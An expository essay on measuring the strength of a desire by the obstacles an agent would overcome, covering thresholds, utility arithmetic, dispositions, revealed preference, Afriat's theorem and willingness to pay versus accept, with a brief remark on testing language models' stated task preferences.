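# Measuring how much an agent wants something by the obstacles it would overcome

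## What it means to want one thing more than another

Some desires are stronger than others, and people rely on the difference when they explain what somebody did. In *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, Burdman (2025) describes Martha, who drives for three hours to see Maia although she knows they will have only a short time together. Most people would accept the explanation that Martha wanted to see Maia very badly, because the drive was so long. If Maia had lived around the corner, an observer could have concluded very little from the visit, since someone with only a mild wish for company would have gone too.

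That everyday reasoning contains a way to measure desire. An *obstacle* is anything that makes getting a thing more burdensome for the agent (the person, animal or machine that wants it), such as distance, price, effort, pain, danger, delay or shame. The *obstacle measure* is the proposal that an agent wants a thing more strongly if it would still choose it despite more or greater obstacles. The agent's *threshold* is the greatest obstacle of a given kind at which it would still choose the thing. If Martha would drive five hours to see Maia, but no longer, her threshold for the visit is five hours of driving.

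One drive gives only a lower bound on Martha's threshold. She will accept at least three hours, but she might have accepted ten. To find an upper bound, an observer needs an occasion when she stays at home, and some confidence that she stayed because of the distance.

Animal researchers use a version of this idea when they make a hen or a rat work for access to something, and economists use another when they ask how much a person would pay for something.

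### Desires and preferences

A desire has one object, as when Martha wants to see Maia, while a preference has two, as when somebody prefers mangoes to peaches. A person can have one without the other, for example by preferring a filling to an extraction but wanting neither, or by wanting two things for years without ever having had to rank them.

Most definitions of a "stronger" desire rely on preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), philosophers typically count one desire as stronger than another if the agent would act on it rather than the other, all else being equal, when the agent believes it could satisfy either desire by a separate action but not both. Burdman mentions the related "law of desire", the generalisation that someone who desires two incompatible things will, other things being equal, pursue the one she desires more strongly, if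 she acts at all.

These formulas apply to desires that compete, but many desires never do. Burdman reports wanting to go to the next Juana Molina concert and also wanting soup for lunch, the first much more than the second. In an ordinary week, he has no reason to choose between them. One could invent a situation that forces the choice, but it is simpler to ask how far he would walk in the rain for the soup and how far for the concert. Much of the measure's appeal is that it uses the same kind of obstacle to compare desires that never compete.

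The obstacle method still relies on preferences. When Martha sets off to see Maia, she chooses the visit and three hours of driving over an afternoon at home. We infer the strength of one desire from a series of such choices, in which the burden on one side grows. The result therefore also depends on what she could do at home. If there were a good party next door, Martha might refuse a drive that she would accept on a dull Sunday, even if her wish to see Maia were equally strong on both days.

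### Order and amount

Wanting one thing "more" than another can mean two things. An *ordinal* scale gives only the order of the items, as finishing places do in a race. A *cardinal* scale also gives the distances between them, as finishing times do. Saying that an agent wants the concert more than the soup is an ordinal claim, but saying that it wants the concert much more is already a cardinal one.

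Thresholds may not be a cardinal measure of wanting, even though they are numbers. Suppose a man would walk up to twenty kilometres for a concert and up to one for soup. He doesn't necessarily want the concert twenty times as much, because the twentieth kilometre, on sore feet, is probably harder for him than the first. Even ranking the concert above the soup assumes that a kilometre is as much of a burden to him on the way to a concert as on the way to lunch.

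Cardinal information can nevertheless come out of plain choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits von Neumann and Morgenstern, writing in 1944, with a foundational result of this sort: given a large enough set of pairwise preferences from a minimally rational person, one can work out how much she prefers each thing to the others. The device that makes it possible is to put gambles among the options. Say that Martha ranks a visit to Maia above a telephone call, and a call above no contact at all. Offer her either the call for certain, or a gamble in which she gets the visit with probability *p* and otherwise no contact. Raise *p* from zero until she no longer cares which she gets. If that happens at *p* = 1/4, then, with the visit set at 1 and no contact at 0, the call must stand at

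1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0 = 0.25.

The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Changing them doesn't change the ratios between gaps. For Martha, the step from no contact to a call is always a third as big as the step from a call to a visit. But she wants the visit four times as much as the call only if we count from no contact.

A gamble of this kind is also a sort of obstacle, because Martha has to accept the risk of ending up with nothing. We can do the same arithmetic with hours of driving or sums of money only under certain conditions, which need to be stated formally.

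### Trying, and being disposed to try

In *Intention*, a book about what makes an action intentional, Anscombe (1957) wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". This describes a sign of wanting, though philosophers often quote it and sometimes treat it as a definition. Anscombe thought human wanting required more than movement towards a thing. If someone wants something, she held, one can always ask what they want it for, or what is desirable about it, until they give an answer that makes its appeal clear.

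A threshold also can't answer her question "what for?" Martha may want the visit for its own sake, which philosophers call an *intrinsic* desire, or as a means to something else, such as collecting money Maia owes her, which they call an *instrumental* desire. It may well be both. Her willingness to drive for three hours reflects everything she expects the visit to bring, and an observer who knows only how far she would drive can't tell how much each reason contributes.

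By itself, though, the remark about trying gives only a yes-or-no test of whether the creature tries to get the thing. The obstacle measure makes wanting a matter of degree, based on how much the creature would put up with before it stopped trying.

One obvious difficulty is that an agent can want something without trying to get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Janet, who craves a yellow mango but has none in the house and isn't willing to go shopping. Surely she still wants one. The usual answer is that a desire is a *disposition*, a fact about what something would do under given conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. A glass in a cupboard is fragile in this sense, even if nobody drops it. Janet would get herself a mango if it were more convenient. Taking one from the fridge is within her threshold and going to the shop is beyond it, so her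 desire is real but, at that moment, rather weak.

A common form of this theory, which the encyclopedia associates with the philosopher Michael Smith, defines desiring something as being disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Without the reference to belief, a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter, because she is disposed to do it. Behaviour then depends on beliefs as well as desires, so Janet will stay at home if she wrongly thinks that the fridge is empty.

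The obstacle measure concerns what an agent *would* do, but observers see only what it does, so they must always infer the first from the second. Burdman warns against reading the strength of a motive directly from behaviour. A strong desire may never lead to action because a stronger one outweighed it each time. He also borrows a more extreme case from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which lightning leaves a man permanently unable to attempt anything. Burdman thinks there would still be a fact about which of the man's desires was stronger when the lightning struck, and no later test of what he will overcome could reveal it.

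### Now, and in general

Philosophers distinguish *occurrent* desires, which are active at the moment, from *standing* desires, which a person has whether or not they are active. Burdman's example of an occurrent desire is a pregnant woman who doesn't usually care for strawberries but one day craves them badly. His example of a standing desire is a student who wants to graduate throughout her four years of study, including the hours when she is asleep. In the standard examples, an occurrent desire is one that the person feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term a little more widely, for any desire that currently plays some role in the mind, even if the person is unaware of it.

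A test with obstacles measures a desire only at the time of the test. The pregnant woman might cross town for strawberries on Tuesday and refuse to cross the street for them a week later, and both results would be accurate. An observer would be wrong to treat Tuesday's result as a fact about her general tastes. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that the student wants her degree less because she skips a lecture on a wet morning, when her desire for it may not have changed.

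The strength of a standing desire may also have aspects that no single test could measure. Burdman names two, how long the desire persists and how often it returns. His example of the second is Renata, a teenager who thinks about an electric guitar several times a day, compares models and plans how to get the money. Offering her a guitar for a certain number of hours' work would show what she would do for it today. To learn how long her desire persists and how often it returns, an observer would have to repeat the offer over weeks or months, or look at hardships that a person accepts day after day. Professional athletes, for example, need a lasting desire to keep accepting hours of training and strict rules about food.

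### Which kind of strength the measure is about

So far "strength" has meant readiness to act, but it can mean other things. Burdman discusses the three main accounts philosophers have offered of what makes a desire strong. On the phenomenological account, a desire is strong if it feels intense. On the valuational account, it is strong if its object seems very good to the agent, or if the agent's brain treats the object as a large reward. On the motivational account, it is strong if it has great power to make the agent try to satisfy it.

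The obstacle measure fits the motivational account. It measures *motivational strength*, and it indicates feeling or apparent value only to the extent that these vary with the readiness to act. Burdman holds that all three accounts capture something and that none has priority, so for him a high threshold would show that a desire is strong in one respect but leave open whether it is strong in the other two.

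Ordinary speech doesn't separate these senses of wanting, though the difference sometimes matters a good deal. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, which is being disposed for whatever reason to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. Martha's three hours are good evidence that she wanted to go in the behavioural sense, but poor evidence that she was attracted to going if she went because she had promised, and dreaded every minute.

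The measure also doesn't apply to wants that no action could help satisfy. For example, a mathematician may want a certain proposition to be true, but she can't make it true by overcoming obstacles.

### Agents that can't say, or whose word is in doubt

An observer could often learn which of two things an adult wants more by asking her, if she is honest and knows what she wants. The obstacle measure is useful mainly when asking is impossible or the answer is hard to trust.

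Animals and infants are the clearest cases. Burdman remarks that both seem to have desires, while it is controversial to say that they have beliefs or judgements in the standard sense. A hen can't say how much she wants a nest, but an experimenter can fit a heavier door in front of it and see whether she still pushes through.

Adults can say how strong their desires are, but their reports are not always reliable. Most research on craving in addiction relies on questionnaires, and Burdman notes that these often let respondents decide what counts as a "strong" craving. He suspects that many of them rate how intense the craving feels. The ratings are rarely near the top of the scale, which is odd if addiction is the model of a powerful desire. Reports also shift with circumstances. In an experiment by Juliano and Brandon (1998), which Burdman cites, smokers reported more craving when the researchers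 had led them to expect a chance to smoke soon. Burdman thinks the expectation made the desire more noticeable without making it stronger. That interpretation is open to dispute, and the ratings alone can't settle whether it is correct.

Reports of preferences are even more doubtful when they come from artificial systems. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can readily generate a statement about which of two tasks it prefers. It learned to do this from human writing, and its developers may have trained it further in how to talk about itself, so it could make the statement whether or not anything in its behaviour corresponds to it. An observer can instead add a drawback to the favoured task and see whether the model still picks it, but must then decide what counts as a drawback for a program that has no body to tire and no free time to lose.

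## How a set of obstacles becomes a scale of desire

Martha's five-hour threshold covers only driving. A high fare, a snowstorm or an angry employer could also be an obstacle to visiting Maia, and a full account of how much she wants the visit should cover those too. We can imagine a list of every obstacle, single or combined, that an agent could face in getting a thing x. Each entry describes a burden completely, for example "a 3 km walk in the rain" or "a €10 fee and an hour's wait". Let W(x) be the set of entries under which the agent would still choose x over going without it.

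These sets give a rule for comparing desires. An agent wants x at least as much as z if W(x) contains everything in W(z), and wants x more if W(x) also contains something that W(z) lacks. The rule needs no numbers or exchange rate between kilometres and euros, because it compares the two goals one obstacle at a time. This rule and the small model that follows explain the idea in the ordinary terms of decision theory, and are not an established theory of desire.

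Without an exchange rate, some pairs of desires have no ranking. Suppose Carla would walk up to 3 km for a free concert and up to 4 km for a free book. If both were next door, she would pay up to €12 for the concert and up to €8 for the book. A 4 km walk is then in W(book) but not in W(concert), while a €10 fee is in W(concert) but not in W(book). Neither set contains the other, so the rule doesn't rank either desire above the other. It doesn't rank them as equal either, because the two sets aren't identical. Mathematicians call an order that ranks only some pairs a *partial* order.

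In *Truth as Utility*, a paper on automated reasoning, Ruspini (2013) similarly measures how far one situation is preferable to another by the resources we would spend to be in the first instead of the second. He notes that these amounts do not, in general, determine a unique scale of desirability, but that a family of scales will always reproduce them. He interprets each scale in the family as a different criterion for preferring one solution to another. We could treat Carla's choices the same way, with one scale for how far she would walk and another for how much she would pay.

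### One kind of obstacle

Any two goals can be compared if the list contains only one kind of obstacle. Suppose the list contains only walks, and for each goal x the agent would take any walk up to some distance and refuse any longer one. W(x) is then the set of walks up to that distance, so for any two goals, one set contains the other.

To get from an order to amounts, let u stand for the agent's *utility*, a number that represents how much she wants an outcome. Write Δu(x) for the difference between her utility with x and her utility if she does nothing. If the obstacle has size c, and each unit of it takes k off her utility, she will choose x when

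Δu(x) > k·c.

Dividing both sides by k gives the threshold, the size at which she stops:

c* = Δu(x)/k.

The number k is her *cost weight*. It varies between people for reasons such as fitness, income or a bad knee. The formula also assumes she is certain to get x once she overcomes the obstacle.

The formula uses a difference in utility because a utility level has no meaning by itself. Phillips-Brown (2021), in *What does decision theory have to do with wanting?*, represents a stronger preference as a larger difference between two utilities. Williams (2022), in *Aptness and means-end coherence*, makes the more general point that if several numerical models represent someone's desires equally well, only what those models have in common is a real feature of the desires. For his own purposes, he assumes an *interval scale*, on which the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, as with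 temperature.

The threshold passes Williams's test. Adding a constant to u does not change Δu(x). Multiplying u by 10 makes Δu(x) ten times as large, but it also makes k ten times as large, since k measures the loss of utility per kilometre, so the agent stops at the same place. An observer can therefore infer only the ratio Δu(x)/k from how far the agent walks, not Δu(x) or k separately.

Because Δu(x) is a difference, a high threshold may also reflect how bad the alternative is. Phillips-Brown imagines a person whose kidnappers offer a choice between shooting one of two people and doing nothing, in which case both will die. Shooting is the better option, he argues, but in an ordinary sense the person doesn't want to do it. If there were obstacles to shooting, the person might go through a great deal to be allowed to do it. Δu would be very large, but it would be a mistake to call this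 a strong desire to shoot someone.

### Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana will walk at most 6 km to a concert and at most 2 km to a library, and Ben will walk at most 2 km to the concert. An observer has seen each of them accept some walks and refuse others, so these distances are thresholds, not just lower bounds.

For Ana, the formula gives 6 = Δu(concert)/k and 2 = Δu(library)/k. If we divide the first equation by the second, k cancels:

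Δu(concert)/Δu(library) = 6/2 = 3.

So Ana's preference for the concert over an evening at home is three times as strong as her preference for the library over an evening at home. We can tell this without knowing whether she is an athlete or has a bad hip, because her ability to walk is the same for both trips.

The ratio does depend on the evening at home. Suppose a friend comes round, and the company is worth as much to Ana as avoiding one kilometre of walking. Staying home is now more attractive, so her thresholds fall to 5 km and 1 km. The ratio rises from 3 to 5, although neither the concert nor the library has changed. The gap between the thresholds is still 4 km. "Three times as much" is therefore true only if we measure from what she would otherwise be doing.

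The comparison with Ben is much weaker. Dividing Ana's threshold for the concert by Ben's gives

6/2 = (Ana's Δu/Ben's Δu) × (Ben's k/Ana's k).

The weights no longer cancel, because they belong to different people. The product on the right has to equal 3, and many pairs of numbers give that product. Perhaps a kilometre is equally burdensome to both, and Ana wants the concert three times as much as Ben does. Perhaps they want it equally, and a kilometre is three times as burdensome to Ben. Or perhaps Ben wants it twice as much as Ana does, but a kilometre is six times as burdensome to him. We can still predict that if the concert is 4 km away, Ana will go and Ben won't.

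Measuring how tired Ana and Ben each get would help account for the bad knee, but it wouldn't supply a common unit of utility. On an interval scale, we can multiply all of Ana's numbers by 10 and leave Ben's alone, and both models will still fit everything either of them chooses. To say that Ana wants the concert more than Ben does, an observer needs a further assumption that puts the two on one scale, for example that an hour of similar exhaustion is equally bad for both.

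If Ben would walk at most 1 km to the library, his ratio is 2, which we can compare with Ana's 3. Ana wants the concert more, relative to the library, than Ben does. But Ben could still want both the concert and the library more than Ana does.

### When the last kilometre is the hardest

So far we have treated every kilometre as equally hard, which is false for most walkers. To allow for this, we can replace k·c with k·g(c), where g is any function that keeps rising as c rises. Ana now stops where g(c*) = Δu(x)/k.

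The order of her desires stays the same. A larger Δu(x) still means a larger g(c*) and, because g always rises, a larger c*, so she still wants the concert more than the library. But the ratio of her desires is now g(6)/g(2), which the two walks don't determine unless we know g. If burden grows with the square of the distance, the ratio is 36/4 = 9. If the first steps are the worst and burden grows with the square root, the ratio is about 1.7.

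To recover amounts, an observer has to learn about g from some other kind of choice, such as choices between gambles. Suppose Martha's gambles imply that a telephone call is worth a quarter as much to her as a visit, and the most she would drive for the visit is five hours. If every hour is equally burdensome, she should drive at most an hour and a quarter to reach a telephone. If she would drive up to two and a half hours, then half the drive carries only a quarter of the burden, as it would if burden grew with the square of the time.

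We can also determine g without any gambling, by driving Ana to the library, letting her rest, and then offering her the concert instead. If each kilometre is equally burdensome, she should be willing to walk 6 − 2 = 4 km to make the exchange. If burden grows with the square of the distance, the exchange is worth 36 − 4 = 32 units to her, and she should be willing to walk about 5.7 km. Ruspini uses three-way comparisons of this sort as a condition on rational preference: the burden we would accept to get from one situation to another must not exceed a limit, which he sets by the burdens we would accept for the two stages of a journey through a third. If the limit is the sum of the two stages, both of Ana's answers satisfy the condition, so we need the length of the walk she accepts to determine g.

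### A test of consistency

All of this assumes that the burden of a walk doesn't depend on where Ana is going. A cost is *separable* if its burden on the agent is the same whatever the goal. A fee is often close to separable, since a person who has paid €10 is €10 poorer whether they spent it on music or a book.

The assumption implies that every kind of obstacle gives the same ranking of goals, which an observer can check. Suppose there are several kinds of obstacle, all separable, each with its own weight and its own rising function g. For each kind, the threshold for x is the point at which the burden reaches Δu(x), so the same number sets the thresholds for walking, paying and waiting in the cold. If that number is larger for the concert than for the book, all three thresholds must be higher for the concert. Combinations of obstacles must give the same ranking too, because whether the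 agent would overcome a combination for x depends only on whether its burdens add up to less than Δu(x). The sets W(x) and W(z) must therefore nest.

Carla fails the test because she would pay more for the concert than for the book (€12 against €8) but walk farther for the book than for the concert (4 km against 3 km). One explanation is that a long walk spoils the concert but not the book. She will have to stand for three hours on tired legs to hear the band, but she can read the book in bed.

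Some numbers show how this could produce her choices. Let a euro cost her 1 unit of utility, and let a kilometre cost 2. Starting fresh, she gains 12 from the concert and 8 from the book. Each kilometre also takes 2 units off her enjoyment of the concert. She will therefore walk to the concert only while

12 − 2c > 2c,

which gives a threshold of 3 km. For the book the condition is 8 > 2c, which gives 4 km. There is nothing irrational about Carla, and her desires needn't have changed between the two tests. The walk simply did two things at once: it stood in the way of the concert, and it made the concert worse.

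One remedy is to compare her desires only by obstacles that don't change the goals, such as the fee. Another is to describe the goals more finely, so that "the concert on fresh legs" and "the concert on sore legs" are different goals that she wants to different degrees. That keeps the model consistent, but if every distance creates a new goal, an observer can no longer find out how much she wants any one of them by making the walk longer.

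A failed test shows that some assumption is wrong, though not which one. Carla may have been tired on the day of the walking test, or she may have had something better to do at home. A test can also pass when an assumption is wrong. Suppose each kilometre took only 0.4 units off her enjoyment of the concert. She would then walk up to 12/2.4 = 5 km to hear it, and the concert would still rank first, as it does in money, even though the walk spoils it a little. An observer could catch this by comparing ratios as well as ranks. The ratio is 12/8 = 1.5 in money but 5/4 = 1.25 in walking. If each euro and each kilometre carries a constant burden, separable costs would make the two ratios equal. But if burdens rise unevenly, the ratios can differ even when the costs are separable.

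Even the stricter test would miss a distortion that affects every goal by the same proportion. If walking reduced the value of the concert and the book by the same fraction, the ratio of the two thresholds would stay at 1.5.

### Counting obstacles

A single exception can break the nesting. Suppose Ana would accept a lift from her former husband to the library, but not to the concert, where all their friends would see them arrive together. W(library) now contains an entry that W(concert) lacks, so the rule no longer ranks the two, even though she would still put up with far more to hear the music. A natural response is to ignore the exception and count the entries in each set.

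In *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, Manley and Wasserman (2008) propose a count of this kind for dispositions in general. A desire is usually taken to be a disposition to act, so their proposal bears directly on W(x). Philosophers had tried to analyse a disposition such as fragility with a single conditional, saying that a thing is fragile if it would break when dropped. Manley and Wasserman object, among other things, that a conditional is only true or false, so this analysis can't capture how one glass can be more fragile than another.

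*On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* (Vetter 2011) sets out Manley and Wasserman's alternative. A thing has a disposition if it would show the relevant behaviour in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases, where each case is one specific way for the triggering condition to occur. One thing has more of the disposition than another if it would show the behaviour in more of these cases. The proposal deals well with exceptions. Manley and Wasserman imagine a sturdy concrete block that shatters only if it lands on one particular corner, at just the right angle and with just the right force. The block isn't fragile, because it breaks in so few cases. A crystal glass that survives one special kind of fall is still fragile, because it breaks in so many others. Ana's desire for the concert is like the glass's fragility. She wouldn't go if she had to accept a lift from her former husband,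 but she still has the desire because she would go in so many other cases.

When there is only one kind of trigger, counting cases amounts to finding a threshold. Vetter (2013) observes in *Multi-track dispositions* that a more fragile glass will generally break under a lighter blow. A stronger desire, by contrast, takes a heavier obstacle to stop it, but in both cases a single cut-off separates the conditions that produce the behaviour from those that don't.

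Most dispositions, however, have several kinds of trigger. A glass may break because someone drops it, hits it with a spoon or sings at it. Vetter argues that no single conditional can cover them all. If we define fragility by hammer blows, a glass that breaks in a fall hasn't shown that it is fragile. If we define it as breaking under every sort of stress, many fragile things don't meet the definition, because they survive a change of temperature. Wanting raises the same difficulty. If we define it by walking, Carla's €12 is no sign that she wants the concert, and if we define it as accepting every obstacle, nobody counts as wanting anything.

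A count also has to allow for chance. Vetter asks us to imagine an object that has, in every kind of fall, a 99 per cent chance of breaking and a 1 per cent chance of surviving. Surely it is fragile, but there is no kind of fall in which it would break without exception, so a count of such kinds comes to zero. Her solution is to count complete individual situations, each with its own outcome, instead of general types. People are a bit like that object. Ana may accept a 5 km walk on nine evenings out of ten, and W(x), which records only what she would choose, has no place for the tenth. One way to include it is to give each obstacle o a weight m(o), with the weights adding up to 1, and to let p(x, o) be the probability that she chooses x when she meets it. The strength of her desire is then

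S(x) = the sum, over all obstacles o, of m(o) × p(x, o).

### Why a count needs weights

We need the weights m(o) because counting obstacles is not enough when there are infinitely many. There are infinitely many distances between 0 and 6 km, and just as many between 0 and 2 km, since each distance in the longer stretch can be paired with one a third as long in the shorter. To say that Ana accepts "more" walks for the concert in a numerical sense, we have to measure the stretches, for instance in kilometres. Storrs-Fox (2023), discussing a similar proposal about abilities in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, agrees that we can make sense of proportions among infinitely many situations, but calls the task "far from straightforward".

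The proportion also depends on which cases we count. Vetter estimates that a typical fragile thing would break in at least 70 per cent of the cases in which somebody drops it, but in perhaps fewer than 1 per cent of all situations, because in most of them it is safely in a cupboard. She complains that the phrase "suitable proportion" leaves open the question "suitable for what?" Similarly, Ana accepts 60 per cent of walks to the concert if the list stops at 10 km, and 6 per cent if it stops at 100 km. Neither figure is *the* strength of her desire. Her figures for the library are 20 per cent and 2 per cent, so the concert's figure is three times the library's on both lists.

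When there are several kinds of obstacle, their weights can also decide the order. Carla's list contains walks of up to 5 km and fees of up to €20, and equal increments count equally within each kind. For the concert, she accepts 60 per cent of the walks and 60 per cent of the fees. For the book, she accepts 80 per cent of the walks and 40 per cent of the fees. If walks and fees each carry half the total weight, both goals score 60 per cent. The book ranks higher if walks carry slightly more than half, and the concert ranks higher if they carry slightly less. Her choices give us no reason to prefer one weighting over another. We could weight obstacles by how often she meets them, but then her desires would seem to change whenever she moved house.

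When one set of obstacles contains the other, counting adds little, because every weighting that gives some weight to the extra obstacles produces the same order. Otherwise, the order depends on the weights, though the choice of weights sometimes hardly matters. Ana's concert ranks above her library unless we give one embarrassing lift more weight than all the walks between 2 and 6 km, which would be hard to defend. Carla's case is harder because the order depends on how many euros we decide a kilometre is worth, and an observer who reports only her total score hides that decision.

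## How the obstacle measure compares with revealed preference in economics

Economists have long inferred what people want from what they do. A *revealed preference* is a ranking of options that an observer infers from what someone chooses when other options are available. A *stated preference* is a ranking that the person reports without facing the consequences of the choice.

Revealed preference began with a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson. Economists had mostly given up trying to measure utility by then, but he complained that even the most modern analysis "shows vestigial traces of the utility concept". He wanted to derive the laws of consumer demand from restrictions on observable choices. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, suggests that Samuelson's main motive was the common view that nobody could measure utility, which seemed to leave economics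 on shaky foundations.

### Consistent and inconsistent shopping

In the standard setting, a consumer has a fixed sum to spend and each good has a price. A *bundle* is a list of quantities, one for each good. If she buys bundle A when she could have afforded bundle B, we infer that she likes A at least as much as B.

Samuelson's *weak axiom of revealed preference* is a test of whether a consumer's choices are consistent. If she chooses bundle A when she could afford a different bundle B, she must never choose B when she could afford A.

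Suppose Dina spends €80 a month on concert tickets and books. Prices change between May and June, and so does what she buys:

| Bundle | Cost in May (ticket €20, book €10) | Cost in June (ticket €10, book €20) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 tickets, 2 books | €80 (Dina buys this) | €70 |
| 2 tickets, 3 books | €70 | €80 (Dina buys this) |

Dina violates the axiom, because in each month she could have afforded the bundle she bought in the other month. In May, June's bundle would have left her €10, enough for a fourth book. If she would always rather have an extra book than not, she must like May's bundle more than June's. In June, May's bundle would have left her €10 for an extra ticket, so by the same reasoning she must like June's bundle more than May's, and no utility function can rank each bundle above the other.

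This needn't mean that Dina is irrational. Her tastes may have changed in June, and the axiom assumes that they stay the same. The economist Amartya Sen gave an example in which only the menu changes. A polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl, but takes one when there are two. He therefore chooses nothing over an apple on one occasion and an apple over nothing on another. We can restore consistency by treating "the last apple" and "an apple" as different options, much as we separated the concert on fresh legs from the concert on sore legs.

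### What Afriat's theorem recovers

The weak axiom compares only two bundles at a time, so it can miss a longer cycle in which someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. In 1950 the economist Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger axiom that rules out cycles of any length. Beck explains that with this addition, Samuelson's approach has the same implications for demand as the utility theory he wanted to replace.

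Economists now often use a version that allows for ties, the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*. A consumer violates it if a chain of her purchases leads from a bundle back to itself, where at each step she could have afforded the next bundle, and at least one step led to a bundle cheaper than the one she bought. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the results based on this condition. The central one is a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967. It applies to any finite list of prices and purchases, which is the kind of data economists have. If the list contains no such chain, there is a utility function under which every purchase was the best the consumer could afford. The function can always be continuous, strictly increasing (more of any good is better) and concave (roughly, extra units add less and less).

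Revealed preference requires some assumption that more is better. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without one, every list of purchases fits a consumer who is indifferent between all bundles.

We can also see from the theorem how little a few purchases show about intensity. To build the utility function, we look for a utility u for each purchase and a positive number λ for each, which stands for the value of an extra euro to the consumer at the time. For every pair of purchases s and t, the numbers must satisfy

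u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of s at t's prices − cost of t at t's prices).

Suppose Dina makes the same purchase in May, but in June she buys six tickets and one book. This costs €80 in June and would have cost €130 in May, so she couldn't have afforded it then. She could have afforded May's bundle in June, for €70. Her choices are now consistent, and the two inequalities are

u(June) ≤ u(May) + 50 × λ(May)

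u(May) ≤ u(June) − 10 × λ(June).

June's bundle must therefore have the higher utility, by at least 10 × λ(June) and at most 50 × λ(May). If both λs are 1, any difference from 10 to 50 fits Dina's purchases. If λ(May) is 100 instead, a difference of 5,000 fits them too. Her purchases show which bundle she prefers but not by how much.

If we assume that an extra euro mattered equally to her in both months, we can set both λs to 1 and conclude that she prefers June's bundle by an amount worth between €10 and €50. The obstacle measure relies on the same kind of assumption. When we compared Ana's thresholds for the concert and the library, we assumed that a kilometre had the same weight k on both trips.

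### Each obstacle as a price

Any obstacle can be treated as a price. If Ana has €50 and a concert costs €10, she chooses between "the concert and €40" and "no concert and €50". If she pays, she reveals that she prefers the concert and €40. Each fee in W(concert), the set of obstacles under which she would still choose the concert, corresponds to a choice like this from a different budget set. When the obstacle is a walk, she gives up rest instead of money.

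Earlier we assumed that Ana accepts every obstacle up to some threshold and refuses every larger one. When the obstacle is a fee, we can derive this from consistent choice. Suppose that, with the same €50 and the same tastes, she would pay €10 for the concert but refuse to pay €5. Her refusal means that she likes €50 without the concert at least as much as the concert and €45. She likes the concert and €45 more than the concert and €40, because she would rather have more money. But paying €10 means that she likes the concert and €40 at least as much as €50 without the concert. These rankings form a cycle, so if her choices are consistent and she would pay €10, she would also pay €5. An observer who sees her accept €10 and refuse €15 can therefore infer that she would accept every fee below €10 and refuse every fee above €15.

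The obstacle measure adds an indication of how strong a preference is. If the concert and the library are both next door and Ana can go to only one, she chooses the concert, but so would someone who barely prefers it. We can distinguish the two people by moving the concert farther away and leaving the library where it is. As we saw, Ana would walk 4 km to go to the concert instead of the library if every kilometre is equally burdensome, so she will switch to the library once the concert is farther away than that. Someone who would walk at most 2.1 km to the concert and 2 km to the library will switch once the concert is more than 100 metres away. These choices are ordinary revealed preferences, for instance between "the concert after a 3 km walk" and "the library next door".

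To provide this extra information, the obstacle measure relies heavily on counterfactuals, which are claims about what Ana would do in situations that never arise. If Dina made two purchases, a strict follower of Samuelson needs to explain only those two facts.

In practice, economists usually go further. The economists Bernheim and Rangel, whom Beck quotes, describe the usual procedure as fitting a utility function to observed choices and using it to infer choices from option sets nobody has observed. Many functions can fit Dina's receipts, so her predicted purchases depend partly on which one the economist picks. The obstacle measure is more exposed to this problem because it defines the strength of a desire by the whole set of choices.

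### Naming a price

Economists also measure thresholds directly. *Willingness to pay* is the most money, or another specified currency, that someone would give up for a thing, so it is a threshold with money as the obstacle. Carla's willingness to pay for the concert next door was €12.

We could ask Carla for this number, but that would give us only a stated preference. She might name a low figure in the hope of a discount, or a high one to seem cultured. In 1964 Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published a procedure that removes the reason to do either:

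1. Carla names the highest price she would pay for a ticket.
2. The experimenter draws a price at random, say between €0 and €20.
3. If the random price is no higher than hers, she must buy the ticket at the random price.
4. If it is higher, she keeps her money and gets no ticket.

Carla's best answer is €12, because the number she names determines whether she buys but doesn't affect the price. If she names €9 and the draw is €11, she misses a ticket worth €1 more to her than its price. If she names €15 and the draw is €14, she pays €14 for a ticket worth €12 to her. If she names €12, she always buys when the price is below what the ticket is worth to her and never when it is above.

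The procedure gets around the problem of counterfactuals. By naming €12, Carla commits herself to a yes or a no at every price on the list, and the draw determines which of those answers she must act on. She doesn't know in advance which one it will be, so she has a reason to answer accurately at every price. An experimenter could do the same with distance by having Ana name the longest walk she would accept and then drawing a distance, as long as Ana had to walk it if it was within her limit.

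But the procedure works only if the participant understands the rules and trusts the experimenter to follow them. Someone who treats it as haggling will name too low a price. A hen can't use it, so animal researchers vary the work she must do for a resource and record how much she takes at each level, which gives them a demand curve.

### Buying and selling

*Willingness to accept* is the least money someone would take to give up something she has, or to go without something she could have. It is also a threshold. An owner who turns down €5 for a mug has, in effect, paid €5 to keep it.

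Even in standard theory, the most a person would pay for something can differ from the least she would accept to sell it. Suppose Elena has €100, the utility of her money is its square root, and owning a picture adds 2 to her utility. Without the picture, her utility is √100 = 10. If she buys it, she needs only €64 to keep her utility at 10, so she will pay up to 100 − 64 = €36. If she already owns the picture and has €100, her utility is 12. She would need €144 to keep it there without the picture, so she will sell for no less than 144 − 100 = €44. She is poorer after buying than after selling, so each euro matters more to her when she buys.

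This difference almost disappears for cheap things. If the picture adds only 0.1 to her utility, Elena will pay up to €1.99 for it and sell it for €2.01 or more.

Experiments have found much larger gaps. In a 1990 study, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to half of a group of students and let them trade with the rest. The median owner wanted a little over $5 to sell, while the median student without a mug would pay between $2 and $3. In another of their experiments, owners asked for about $7, but students who could choose to receive either a mug or money picked the money once it reached about $3. Both groups would go home with either a mug or cash, so Elena's kind of calculation can't explain the difference. The researchers proposed that people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, and that owners count giving up the mug as a loss.

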